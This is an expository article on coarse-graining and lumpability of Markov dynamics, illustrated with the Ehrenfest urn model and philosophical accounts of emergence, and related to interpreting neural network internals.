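# Coarse-Graining: How Micro and Macro Descriptions Fit Together, and What This Means for Interpreting Neural Networks

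## Micro theories, macro theories and the map between them

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a system with a simpler one, in which many detailed states count as the same state. The standard example is a gas. A full mechanical description of the air in a room lists the position and velocity of every molecule. A heating engineer works with temperature and pressure instead, and an enormous number of molecular arrangements share any one temperature. Probability theorists call coarse-graining "lumping" and use it to shrink models that have too many states to handle. Philosophers use it to describe how psychology or economics might relate to physics. Researchers who study artificial neural networks also have a complete numerical description of the network and would like a shorter one.

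In all these fields, the interesting question is when the simpler description is a theory in its own right, with laws that work without reference to the detail underneath. The answer depends on exactly how we define "theory", "state" and "simpler".

### States and rules

A dynamical theory consists of a set of states and a rule of evolution, which takes the state at one moment to the state at the next. Carroll and Parola (2024) use this definition in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* to compare theories of the same system. They chose it because older discussions relied on whether large-scale behaviour is "novel" or "surprising", which depends on the observer as much as on the system and is harder to check than states and rules.

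The detailed theory, called the micro theory, has a set of states X and a rule E that takes a system in microstate x to microstate E(x) one step later. If the rule involves chance, E(x) is instead a list of probabilities, one for each possible next microstate.

A partial description of a system counts as a state only if it is enough to predict the next state, so that facts about the more distant past add nothing to the prediction. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2018) describes this condition, the Markov assumption, as a common requirement for defining a system's "state". A particle's position alone is not enough. Two particles at the same point, one moving left and one moving right, will be in different places a moment later, so the state must also include momentum.

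The same fix works in less tidy cases, such as when a person's behavior today depends on something that happened twenty years ago. Carroll and Parola argue that this doesn't violate the assumption, because the old event acts through memories and other traces that exist now, and these belong in the present state. The assumption is mild for fundamental physics, since every currently popular approach satisfies it. It is harder for a simplified theory to satisfy, because the next step may depend on the detail that the theory drops.

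### Four balls in two urns

Tatiana and Paul Ehrenfest proposed a simple model in 1907 that illustrates these ideas. They wanted to explain how a gas spreads between two containers and why it does not seem to spread back. In the model, balls represent molecules and two urns represent the containers. At each step, someone picks a ball at random, with every ball equally likely, and moves it to the other urn.

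With four numbered balls in two urns, a microstate is a string of four digits, with 1 for a ball in the first urn and 0 for a ball in the second. The string 1010 means that balls 1 and 3 are in the first urn. X is the set of all 2⁴ = 16 strings. Each step of E changes exactly one digit, chosen uniformly at random, so 1010 goes to 0010, 1110, 1000 or 1011, each with probability 1/4. *On Aggregation-Quantization Permutability Problem for Discrete-Time Markov Chains* (Doliwa, Siemaszko and Zalewski, 2026) treats the strings as the corners of a cube with as many dimensions as there are balls, and a step as a walk along one randomly chosen edge. For three balls, this is an ordinary cube.

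A small change to the rule can mean that a description no longer counts as a state. Suppose that no ball may move twice in a row. The string 1010 then no longer fixes the probabilities for the next step, because they also depend on which ball moved last. Adding that ball's number to the description repairs the theory, but increases the number of states from 16 to 64.

### The map and its cells

An observer who cannot tell the balls apart can still count those in the first urn. The count is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and these five numbers are the states of a second, less detailed theory, the macro theory. Its set of macrostates is Y and its rule is F. Narita, of Kanagawa University, calls the two descriptions of the urn "full" and "reduced".

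A coarse-graining map Φ is a function from the set of microstates X to the set of macrostates Y, so it assigns exactly one macrostate to every microstate. In the urn example, Φ adds up the digits, so Φ(1010) = 2 and Φ(0111) = 3. All the microstates that Φ sends to the same macrostate form a cell.

| Macrostate (balls in the first urn) | Cell | Size of cell | Chance that the count falls by one | Chance that the count rises by one |
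|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | 4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101, 0011 | 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns give the macro rule F. If k of the N balls are in the first urn, the count falls with probability k/N and rises with probability 1 − k/N, as Doliwa and colleagues state. When the first urn holds most of the balls, a randomly picked ball probably comes from it, so the count drifts back towards the middle.

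Similar maps apply to larger systems. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) describes one that averages the kinetic energy of many particles to obtain a temperature, and another that replaces each block of four atomic magnets with a single magnet pointing the way most of the four do. Astronomers use a third when they predict the Earth's orbit from its centre of mass and momentum, ignoring the positions of its individual particles. Atay and colleagues list several names for such a map, including aggregation, projection and reduction.

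Three details of the definition matter later. We can assume that Φ reaches every member of Y, since a macrostate with no corresponding microstate can be dropped. Φ need not be defined for every microstate. For example, the equations of fluid flow apply to a collection of particles only when there are enough of them, so Φ may be undefined for three molecules in a box. Finally, Carroll and Parola insist that Φ stay the same over time, because if it could change at every step, one could relabel the microstates afterwards so that the macrostates appeared to obey any rule, whatever the balls did.

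The cells of a map form a partition of X, meaning that they don't overlap and together cover all of X. Conversely, any partition of X defines a map that sends each microstate to its cell. Choosing a map therefore means choosing which differences between microstates to ignore. The philosopher List (2022) builds an account of scientific description on this idea in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*. On his account, the concepts of biology distinguish possibilities that lie in different cells of biology's partition but cannot distinguish two that lie in the same cell.

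One partition is coarser than another if it merges the other's cells without splitting any. For many pairs of partitions, neither is coarser. Partitioning the sixteen microstates by which urn holds ball 1 gives two cells of eight. This partition is neither coarser nor finer than the partition by count, because each separates microstates that the other groups together. List concludes that the sciences do not form a single linear hierarchy. Biology and geology, for example, may both be higher-level than physics without either being higher-level than the other.

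### Supervenience

Philosophers call the dependence of macrostates on microstates supervenience. Properties of one kind supervene on properties of another if things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970 to express the idea that two events alike in every physical respect could not differ in any mental respect.

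The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates the idea with a perfect forger, who copies an El Greco painting molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, but it has a different author. The arrangement of colours therefore supervenes on the molecular make-up of the canvas, and authorship does not. In terms of maps, there is a function from molecular states of a canvas to colour arrangements, but none to authors. Authorship would supervene on a larger microstate that covered the painter as well as the canvas.

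In the urn's notation, supervenience means that if Φ(x) and Φ(x′) differ, then x and x′ differ. This holds because Φ is a function. The converse is false because different microstates, such as 1010 and 0110, can have the same count. In general, a macrostate does not determine its microstate. List accordingly treats supervenience itself as a mapping from lower-level to higher-level possibilities, which is usually, but not always, many-to-one.

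The "cannot" is stronger in some cases than in others. Philosophers still dispute whether it is impossible outright, or only contrary to the laws of nature, for a physical duplicate of a conscious person to lack consciousness. In the urn example the impossibility is outright, because the count is defined as the sum of the digits.

Supervenience is a weak condition. There are 10,480,142,147 ways to divide sixteen microstates into cells, and the macrostates supervene on the microstates in every one of them, but nearly all of these divisions are useless for prediction. Supervenience concerns states at a single moment and doesn't determine what happens next, so showing that a simple description supervenes on a detailed one shows only that a map between them exists.

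### Scales and levels

Atay and colleagues capture the missing requirement by distinguishing scales from levels. A scale is the resolution at which someone observes a system and records the data. A level is a description with its own closed rule, meaning that the present macrostate is enough to determine the next one, at least approximately. Formally, Y is a level when some rule F on Y is consistent with E.

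Suppose a gauge on the first urn shows only "empty" or "occupied". This is a valid scale, with one cell of size 1 and one of size 15. "Empty" is always followed by "occupied". From "occupied", the chance of "empty" is 1/4 if the urn holds one ball and zero if it holds more, and the gauge does not distinguish these cases. An observer who remembers that the gauge showed "empty" one step ago knows that the urn now holds exactly one ball, so earlier readings help predict the next one even when the current reading is known. This violates the Markov assumption, so the gauge readings, unlike the ball count, are not states of a theory.

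Finer resolution also does not bring a description steadily closer to being a level, because where the microstates are divided matters more than how many divisions there are. A description that puts all sixteen microstates in one cell has a closed rule, though a vacuous one, since nothing ever changes. Splitting that cell into "empty" and "occupied" destroys closure, and splitting "occupied" further into the counts 1 to 4 restores it.

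Usage varies between fields, as Atay and colleagues acknowledge. List's "levels of description" are partitions or languages that need not have a closed rule, so the gauge readings would qualify under his definition. The narrower sense, which requires a closed rule, is the useful one for asking whether a simple description can stand on its own.

### The vocabulary of neural networks

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. It converts its input, such as a piece of text, into lists of numbers, which pass through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while the trained network runs. The intermediate results of the calculation, called activations, vary with the input.

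A neuron is one hidden unit in such a layer. To compute its activation, the unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function. A common function replaces negative numbers with zero. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −4 and a constant of zero, the sum is 2 and so is the activation. If the second input rises to 2, the sum becomes −2 and the activation is zero.

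Most current language models are transformers, a design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in a survey of research on network internals. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position. A layer has two main parts. The attention module moves information between positions. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, contains the neurons and transforms each position separately. Each part adds its output to the running lists and leaves the earlier contributions in place. These lists are the residual stream. If h₍ℓ₎ stands for the residual stream after layer ℓ, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

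h₍ℓ₎ = h₍ℓ₋₁₎ + (attention output of layer ℓ) + (MLP output of layer ℓ).

A transformer's forward pass fits the definition of a micro theory, with depth in place of time. A microstate is the residual stream at all positions together with the number of the layer just completed, and E applies the next layer. The Markov assumption then holds by construction, since the next layer's output depends only on the current residual stream and the fixed weights. The neurons of a single layer would not be enough to define the state, because the residual stream carries the contributions of earlier layers past them. Two inputs could therefore produce identical activations in all the neurons of one layer and still lead to different results in the next.

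A feature is a property that researchers take a network to represent, such as that the text is in French or that a request is harmful. They usually model it as a direction in activation space, where each point is a possible list of activations, and measure the feature's strength by how far a point lies along that direction. Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly, as any geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects how the network expresses it. A circuit is a set of neurons, features or larger components, with the connections between them, that together perform a task. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads (units that work in parallel inside the attention modules) together let the model pick up a pattern from its input text. In terms of the urn, a list of feature strengths is a candidate macrostate, and a circuit is a candidate for part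 of the rule F.

Barez and colleagues write that people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability researchers can read every weight and activation, but reading billions of numbers is not enough to understand what a network has learned or what it will do with an unfamiliar input. A macro description would supply that understanding if it had few enough states for a person to follow and a rule that still predicted the network's behaviour.

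## The consistency condition: both routes must reach the same macrostate

Suppose someone knows exactly which balls are in which urn and wants to predict the count one step from now. They can apply the micro rule E to the arrangement and then count the balls, or they can count first and apply the macro rule F to the count. The macro theory is consistent with the micro theory if the two answers agree for every microstate x:

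Φ(E(x)) = F(Φ(x)).

Mathematicians draw this condition as a square. The microstate x is at the bottom left and E(x) is at the bottom right, with their macrostates above them. The arrow along the bottom is E, the arrow along the top is F, and both upward arrows are Φ. The square "commutes" if both routes from x to the top right corner, along and then up or up and then along, end at the same macrostate. *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (Jost, 2018) calls the upper process self-contained in that case, because it depends only on information available at the upper level.

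If the two routes agree over one step from every microstate, they agree over any number of steps. For two steps, Φ(E(E(x))) = F(Φ(E(x))) = F(F(Φ(x))), and the same argument extends to more. A forecaster who has counted the balls once therefore doesn't need their arrangement for any later step.

### When a macro rule exists

Usually we have E and a proposed Φ, and need to know whether any F makes both routes reach the same macrostate. If E is deterministic, such an F exists exactly when microstates that share a cell always evolve into the same cell as each other, even if it is not the cell they started in. In symbols, Φ(x) = Φ(x′) must imply Φ(E(x)) = Φ(E(x′)).

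To prove this, suppose first that F exists and that x and x′ share a cell. Then Φ(E(x)) = F(Φ(x)) = F(Φ(x′)) = Φ(E(x′)), so they evolve into the same cell. Conversely, suppose that microstates sharing a cell always evolve into the same cell. To define F at a macrostate y, pick any microstate x in its cell and set F(y) = Φ(E(x)). Any other choice from the cell would give the same answer, so F is well defined, and it satisfies the condition by construction.

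F is also unique. Suppose F and G both complete the square. Every macrostate y has some microstate x in its cell, so F(y) = Φ(E(x)) = G(y). E and Φ together therefore determine the macro rule, though a scientist may discover F by experiment without knowing anything about E.

We can try the test on the four balls by replacing the random draw with a fixed rule. If every ball changes urn at each step, a count of k always becomes 4 − k, so the count passes the test. If only ball 1 changes urn at each step, 1000 goes to 0000, while 0100 goes to 1100. A count of 1 can then become either 0 or 2, so no F exists. The second rule is, if anything, simpler than the first, so a simple micro rule does not guarantee that a natural-looking map will work.

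In Butterfield's (2014) philosophical version of the condition, from *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, the micro and macro dynamics "mesh" when the micro rule takes each cell to a cell. The microstates in a cell only need to land inside one cell, without filling it. Butterfield relies on this looser reading when he models a control system that drives every microstate into one desired macrostate.

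Butterfield uses meshing to judge a dispute about sciences such as psychology and economics. Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that these sciences have laws of their own, even though many different physical states can realise each of their categories. His argument relied on a diagram in which the physical laws keep the realisers of a category together as they evolve. David Papineau objected that Fodor had simply assumed this. Butterfield agrees, and the test above shows why the objection matters. Whether cells stay together depends on the particular E and Φ, and having many microstates per cell does not ensure it. Papineau suggests that selection often explains why realisers stay together, because many everyday and scientific categories come from processes that keep whatever has a certain effect and discard the rest.

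List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, focus on cases where microstates that start in the same cell end up in different ones. In their example, the microstate is a real number that evolves deterministically, and the map rounds it to the nearest integer. Five micro histories round to the same integers up to time 9 and then separate, so the integer description has one past with several possible futures. List and Pivato argue that this leaves room for objective chance at the higher level. A natural objection is that this "chance" is just ignorance of the decimals. They answer that the objection mixes two levels of description, because the higher-level language has no decimals. This answer will only persuade someone who already has a reason to stay at the higher level, and at this stage they present their claim as conditional on staying there.

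### Strong lumpability

The original urn has a random rule, so both routes around the square end in a list of probabilities instead of a single macrostate. For a microstate x and a cell C, let P(x → C) be the total probability of the moves from x that end in C. The condition then requires P(x → C) to be the same for every x in B, for any two cells B and C. Probabilists call this strong lumpability.

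John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved the central theorem about strong lumpability, which is that a partition is strongly lumpable if and only if its macrostates form a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution over microstates. The macro rule F is then given by the values of P(x → C) shared by all microstates x in the same macrostate.

The reasoning is similar to the earlier proof. If all the microstates in a cell have the same chances of moving to each macrostate, the forecast doesn't depend on which of them the system is in. The system's past could only improve the forecast by indicating which microstate it is in, so the past doesn't matter either. If two microstates in a cell have different chances, runs started from each begin in the same macrostate, but no single F gives the right probabilities for both.

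The fair urn meets the consistency condition. From the arrangement 1110, which has a count of 3, a step leads to 0110, 1010, 1100 or 1111, each with probability 1/4. The first three have a count of 2, so the count falls with probability 3/4. The other arrangements with a count of 3 (1101, 1011 and 0111) each lead to a different set of four arrangements, but three of the four again have a count of 2. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, checks in the same way that, for any number of balls, the probabilities for the next count depend only on the current count.

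A small change to the draw breaks this. Suppose ball 1 is bigger than the others, so the person picks it with probability 1/2 and each of the other three with probability 1/6. The chance of reaching a count of 0 is then 1/2 from 1000 but 1/6 from 0100. Both arrangements have a count of 1, so no F can give the right probability for both.

Averaging over the arrangements can give the wrong forecast when the previous count is known. If the four arrangements with a count of 1 are equally likely, the average chance of falling to 0 is (1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6)/4 = 1/4, exactly as in the fair urn, and the averages match for every other count too. But if the count was 0 a moment ago, the ball now in the first urn is the big one with probability 1/2, not the 1/4 that the average assumes. The chance that the ball goes straight back is then (1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)² = 1/3. Because the previous count changes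 the forecast, the count is no longer a state.

One can try to repair a failed map by redrawing its cells. For the biased urn, splitting each cell according to where ball 1 is is enough. A macrostate then consists of the position of ball 1 and the number of other balls in the first urn, which gives eight macrostates. Ball 1 changes urn with probability 1/2. If k of the other three balls are in the first urn, their number falls with probability k/6 and rises with probability (3 − k)/6. None of these probabilities depends on which of the other three balls are in the first urn, so the new map satisfies the consistency condition.

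Butterfield points out that splitting a cell according to where its members go next may not repair a partition, because the new, smaller cells can break up in turn. This happens with the gauge that reads only "empty" or "occupied". Sorting the "occupied" arrangements by their chance of becoming "empty" separates a count of 1 from counts of 2 to 4. The cell for 2 to 4 then fails, because only a count of 2 can fall to 1. Two more rounds of splitting produce a partition that passes, which is the full count. Merging the gauge's cells instead leaves a single cell containing everything. Butterfield warns that merging tends to give large, uninformative cells, and adds that scientists usually have more specific grounds for choosing their macrostates.

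### Weak lumpability

Strong lumpability requires the same macro rule to work for every starting distribution over the microstates. Weak lumpability requires only that the macrostates form a Markov chain for at least one such distribution.

A machine has a light on the outside and a coin hidden inside. While the light is on, the machine checks the coin at each step. If the coin shows heads, the machine turns the light off; if it shows tails, the machine tosses the coin again and leaves the light on. When the light is off, the machine tosses the coin and turns the light back on at the next step. The microstates are on-heads, on-tails and off, but an outside observer sees only "on" and "off".

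This partition is not strongly lumpable, because on-heads leads to "off" with probability 1 and on-tails with probability 0. But if the machine starts with a fair toss, the sequence of "on" and "off" is still a Markov chain. Whenever the light is on, the machine has just tossed the coin, so the light goes off at the next step with probability 1/2, whatever the observer has seen before. If someone opens the machine while the light is on and sets the coin to heads, that probability becomes 1.

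So under weak lumpability, the macro rule's success can depend on how the system starts as well as how it runs. Jost makes the related general point that Markov behaviour at the upper level does not imply that the square commutes. The obvious starting distribution may not help either. The biased urn still fails when all sixteen arrangements are equally likely at the start, as the change from 1/4 to 1/3 showed.

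### Why the map must stay fixed, and where it applies

Carroll and Parola's requirement that Φ stay the same over time prevents an observer from meeting the consistency condition just by changing the map. Suppose the four balls never move, but the observer may use a new map at each step. The observer first reports the number of balls in the first urn, then that number plus one, then plus two, going back to 0 after 4. The reported macrostates exactly match a rule F that adds one at each step, although nothing in the urns has changed.

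The trick works for any F and any deterministic micro rule that one can run backwards. After t steps, use the map

Φₜ(x) = Fᵗ(Φ(E⁻ᵗ(x))).

This traces the system back to its starting microstate, applies the original map to it, and then runs F forwards t times. The macrostates follow F by construction, so their agreement with F isn't evidence about the system. Accounts of neural networks that use a different map at each layer need some other way to rule out this guaranteed agreement.

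Φ can be defined on only some microstates, provided E keeps the system among them for as long as the prediction runs. Otherwise Φ(E(x)) may be undefined. Butterfield treats the Boltzmann, Navier–Stokes and diffusion equations, which describe gases, fluids and spreading substances, as macro rules that mesh with the motion of particles. He adds that the agreement may last only for a limited time, may depend on letting the number of particles tend to infinity and may fail for a small class of microstates. For example, if someone could reverse the velocity of every molecule in a gas that had just spread through a room, the gas would contract again, and the diffusion equation would give the wrong prediction.

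Anyone who proposes such a theory should therefore be able to specify its domain without first checking where its predictions are correct. Otherwise, they could make a poor rule look correct by excluding every microstate where it fails.

### Maps that always pass

Two maps satisfy the condition whatever the micro rule is. The constant map sends every microstate to a single macrostate, so both routes around the square end there. The identity map leaves every microstate as it is, so Y is the same set as X, F is the same rule as E, and the two routes are identical. Both maps exist for the biased urn and for any neural network. Satisfying the condition is therefore not enough to show that a macro theory has captured anything.

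Other maps meet the condition almost as easily. If E never changes some quantity, such as the total energy of an isolated system, then the cells defined by that quantity's values are closed. The macro rule is just that the macrostate never changes, which Butterfield calls trivial.

A less obvious example is the map that records only whether the number of balls in the urn is even or odd. Every step moves exactly one ball, so the count always switches between even and odd. The map therefore meets the consistency condition for both the fair urn and the biased urn. Although the micro rule is random, the macro rule is deterministic and remains exact indefinitely. However, it doesn't help predict how the balls spread between the urns.

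Butterfield discusses other cases in which chance disappears at the higher level, and he separates those where it disappears simply because the cells are very large from those where it does not. Brownian motion is his example of the second kind. Atoms knock a visible particle about, and its path differs on every run, but the probability of finding it in each place follows a deterministic equation.

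A useful macro theory falls between the constant map and the identity. It drops a great deal of detail and still predicts something people want to know. Carroll and Parola think such theories are special, since throwing away information about the microstate generally makes accurate prediction impossible. Jost gives the Hodgkin–Huxley equations as an example from biology. They describe how a nerve cell fires, using the voltage across its membrane and three quantities that control which ions can cross it. Jost notes that the molecular level is much more complicated, and that systems of many interacting neurons need completely different models. He asks why levels with simple, accurate models appear to be so rare, and leaves the question open.

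### Carroll and Parola's kinds of emergence

The square allows many uninteresting cases, so one can require more structure. Carroll and Parola do this by looking at how the parts of the macro system relate to the parts of the micro system.

Featureless emergence requires only a map that satisfies the consistency condition, so the micro theory need not have parts. Their example is classical mechanics emerging from quantum mechanics. The quantum state of several particles is a single wave function, which generally does not split into one piece per particle. Φ maps it to each particle's average position and average momentum. By Ehrenfest's theorem, these averages approximately follow Newton's laws if the wave function nearly separates in this way and each piece stays narrow compared with the distances over which the forces change. Many wave functions share the same averages, so Φ is a coarse-graining,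 but its domain is restricted to wave functions that meet these conditions.

In local emergence, both theories describe collections of parts, and the state of each macro part depends only on its own group of micro parts. Carroll and Parola divide local emergence by the length of the shortest computer program that computes Φ. The emergence is direct if a compact formula can compute Φ. For example, one formula gives the Earth's centre of mass for any arrangement of its particles.

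If defining Φ takes something close to an explicit list, the emergence is incompressible. One example is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. Carroll and Parola argue that one cannot define it much more briefly than by listing which squares are on. The list is short because a glider occupies only a few squares, but no general formula replaces it.

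They offer program length as an objective substitute for the old idea that emergent behaviour is surprising. This removes the observer's feelings from the definition, but they acknowledge that the distinction is a matter of degree and that in general one can only approximate the length of the shortest program. Two people could still disagree about where a particular map falls.

In nonlocal emergence, the macro theory has quantities or interactions that don't follow the micro theory's definition of which parts are near each other. A treaty between countries helps explain what governments do, but nobody can identify it with one particular cluster of particles. The microstate of the world still determines which treaties exist, so Φ is a function.

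In augmented emergence, the macro theory contains variables that the microstate does not determine. Suppose a macro theory of the urn described both the count and a colour, red or blue, that the arrangement of the balls did not determine. The arrangement 1010 would then go with both (2, red) and (2, blue). A function must give exactly one output for each input, so no function from arrangements to these macrostates exists. There is only a relation, a set of pairs listing which microstates can occur with which macrostates. Φ(E(x)) no longer specifies a single macrostate, so the consistency condition cannot be stated in its original form. Supervenience also fails, because two systems could differ in colour with every ball in the same place.

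Carroll and Parola associate this kind with theories on which consciousness is something over and above the physical state of the brain, such as David Chalmers's. They want to show how such a theory could avoid a dilemma. If the micro theory correctly predicts what the particles in a brain will do, the extra variables make no difference to the particles' behavior. If its predictions are wrong, the micro theory seems to be simply false. Carroll and Parola propose that the extra variables have an influence that vanishes when only a few particles interact but appears in certain large systems. Physicists could then confirm the micro theory in every small experiment, and it could still mispredict what brains do. They stress that nothing in current physics suggests that this happens.

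Another difficulty with the category is that whether a macro theory is augmented depends partly on what people are willing to count as part of the micro theory. If the colour affects how the balls move, one could add it to the description of the microstate. Φ would then be a function again, and the emergence would no longer be augmented. Butterfield makes a similar point about forces that act only among many bodies at once. If such forces had existed, he argues, physicists would have investigated them, and the phrase "the physical facts" would have come to include them.

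### Symmetry as a source of closed levels

The fair urn has an exact macro rule because the draw treats all the balls alike. Renumbering the balls relabels the arrangements but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) generalizes this observation.

A symmetry of the micro rule is a permutation g of the microstates that preserves every transition probability, so the chance of going from g(x) to g(x′) equals the chance of going from x to x′. A collection of symmetries is a group if it contains the reverse of each member and the result of performing any two in succession. Any such group defines a macro description in which two microstates share a cell whenever some symmetry in the group turns one into the other. Rosas proves that this macro description is closed.

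Each symmetry g only shuffles the microstates within a cell C. In a Markov chain, the moves from g(x) into C therefore match the moves from x into C one for one, with equal probabilities. So P(g(x) → C) = P(x → C), which is the condition for strong lumpability.

The 24 ways to renumber four balls can turn any arrangement into any other with the same count, so each cell contains all the arrangements with one count. In the biased urn, only the six renumberings that leave ball 1 alone are symmetries. They produce the same eight macrostates that restored consistency there earlier.

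A smaller group of symmetries merges fewer microstates, so a system with many symmetries has a hierarchy of closed descriptions. In the fair urn, one could allow only two swaps, ball 1 with ball 2 and ball 3 with ball 4. The macrostate is then two counts, one for each pair of balls, with nine possible combinations. This description is closed, and merging cells with the same total gives the five counts, which are also closed.

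Tracking only the count can take far less computation. Rosas considers an observer who receives noisy readings of where each ball is and keeps an up-to-date probability for every possible arrangement. With 40 balls there are 2⁴⁰ arrangements, and he estimates that a single update would take a supercomputer about fourteen days. An observer who tracks only the count has 41 probabilities to update, which takes a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). The drawback is that the total of the noisy readings carries less information about the true count than the individual readings do.

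Rosas also tried the idea on a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores patterns and settles into one that resembles its starting state. He stored the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections in a network of 400 neurons. He compared macro descriptions that ignore some or all of these differences in orientation with random descriptions that had the same number of macrostates. The symmetry-based descriptions were substantially better at predicting their own values 250 steps later. Random descriptions are a weak baseline, since in most of them states that start in the same macrostate soon end up in different ones, but the result does show that symmetry can help with prediction in a network.

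Rosas notes that symmetry is sufficient for a closed level but not necessary. For example, a four-state chain that Chakraborty constructs for a different purpose has an exact macro rule but no symmetry except the trivial one that leaves every state in place. Its cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and every state has a 1/2 chance of moving to the other cell, so the partition is strongly lumpable. The chances of staying put are 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for states 1 to 4. A symmetry can only exchange states with equal chances of staying put, so the only nontrivial candidate swaps states 1 and 4 and leaves the others in place. But the chance of moving to state 2 is 0.4 from state 1 and 0.5 from state 4, so this swap is not a symmetry.

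The macro rule for this chain does have a symmetry, since exchanging the two cells leaves it unchanged. *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) notes that Butterfield's condition does not require every symmetry of the macro dynamics to come from one in the micro dynamics. A regularity in a macro theory therefore doesn't prove that the micro theory has a matching one.

A small bias also breaks exact symmetry. If the person at the urn picks ball 1 with probability 0.28 and each of the others with probability 0.24, a count of 1 falls to 0 with probability 0.28 or 0.24, depending on the ball. The count fails the test just as it did when the chances were 1/2 and 1/6, although someone who kept using the fair urn's 1/4 would hardly notice the difference over a single step.

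## When the condition holds only approximately

The slightly biased urn has no exact macro rule for the count, but it does have a good approximate one. To say how good, we need a distance d between macrostates or, if the rule is random, between lists of probabilities for the next macrostate. The closure error δ is the largest gap between the two routes around the square:

δ = max d(Φ(E(x)), F(Φ(x))), taken over all microstates x in a set A.

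Atay and colleagues let A be any set of microstates of interest, so δ can be small for ordinary conditions and large for unusual ones. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) use nearly the same quantity for macro rules that scientists fit to data. They call a description approximately closed if δ stays below a tolerance fixed in advance.

For the urn, let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event. Under the fair urn's rule, a count of 1 falls with probability 0.25. If the ball in the first urn is ball 1, the true probability is 0.28. This is the worst case among the sixteen arrangements, so δ = 0.03. Changing F to use 0.26 for a count of 1 and 0.74 for a count of 3 lowers δ to 0.02. No F can lower it further, because the true probability for a count of 1 can be 0.24 or 0.28, and no single number is within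 less than 0.02 of both. Some of the closure error therefore comes from the choice of F and can be removed by a better fit, while the rest comes from the map.

Neither a small δ nor an exact match proves that a macro theory is useful, since the constant map has δ = 0. Liu and Zhang therefore require a macro theory to have a low closure error, but look elsewhere for evidence of emergence.

### How the error accumulates

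Over many steps, a small δ may or may not matter. Suppose F is deterministic and stretches distances by at most a factor L per step, so that d(F(y), F(y′)) ≤ L·d(y, y′) for any two macrostates. Start both descriptions together, with y₀ = Φ(x₀), and let eₙ be the gap between Φ(xₙ) and yₙ after n steps. The next gap has two sources. The macro rule makes a fresh error of at most δ, and it also stretches the old gap by at most L:

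eₙ₊₁ ≤ δ + L·eₙ.

Since e₀ = 0, repeating this gives eₙ ≤ δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹), which is

eₙ ≤ δ(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1),

or nδ when L is exactly 1. The system must stay inside A throughout, because δ says nothing about microstates outside it.

| L | Bound after 20 steps (δ = 0.01) | Bound after 40 steps (δ = 0.01) | Steps with a guaranteed gap of at most 0.1 (δ = 0.01) | The same with δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
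| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 1.87 | 73.4 | 6 | 16 |

When L is below 1, the macro rule shrinks old errors as fast as new ones arrive, so the gap never exceeds δ/(1 − L). When L is above 1, old errors grow exponentially. In that case, making the one-step rule ten times more accurate extends the guarantee only from six steps to sixteen.

The bound describes the worst case, in which every error is as large as possible and pushes in the same direction. Real errors often partly cancel, and the urn is an extreme example. A step of a Markov chain never increases the distance between two lists of probabilities, so L is at most 1, and with the fair urn's rule the bound after 20 steps is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6. But if the first urn starts empty, the fair rule gives a chance of 0.25 that it is empty again after two steps, and the true figure is 0.28² +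 3 × 0.24² = 0.2512. After 20 steps the two figures differ by less than one in a million. With the biased draw, the system still visits all the arrangements equally often in the long run, so the fair and biased versions settle into the same pattern and the early errors fade.

### Apparent randomness and memory

An observer who sees only macrostates can't compute δ, which requires the microstates. But the condition's failure shows up in other ways, such as making a deterministic system look random. Under the earlier deterministic rule, for example, only ball 1 changes urn at each step. Someone who sees a count of 1 and considers all four arrangements equally likely can say only that the next count will be 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4.

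If the same observer also knows the previous count, the randomness disappears, because ball 1 goes back where it came from and the count always returns to its previous value. The previous count provides the detail that the current count leaves out. Atay and colleagues list both symptoms, randomness and dependence on the past, and note that the second may require a modeller to enlarge the set of macrostates. Here it is enough to use the pair (previous count, current count) as the macrostate.

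They also prove a relation between the two symptoms, using mutual information. I(A; B | C) is the average reduction in uncertainty about A from learning B, for someone who already knows C. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Let Xₜ and Yₜ be the microstate and macrostate at time t, and let "past" stand for all the macrostates before Yₜ. Then

I(Yₜ₊₁; Xₜ | Yₜ) = I(Yₜ₊₁; past | Yₜ) + I(Yₜ₊₁; Xₜ | Yₜ, past).

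The left side is the information that flows from micro to macro, meaning how much the microstate would improve a forecast based on the current macrostate. The first term on the right is the macro memory, or how much the macro past would improve it. The identity holds because the micro theory is Markov, so the past adds nothing for someone who knows Xₜ. The last term can't be negative, and therefore

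I(Yₜ₊₁; past | Yₜ) ≤ I(Yₜ₊₁; Xₜ | Yₜ).

If no information flows up, a condition called information closure, the macro theory has no memory.

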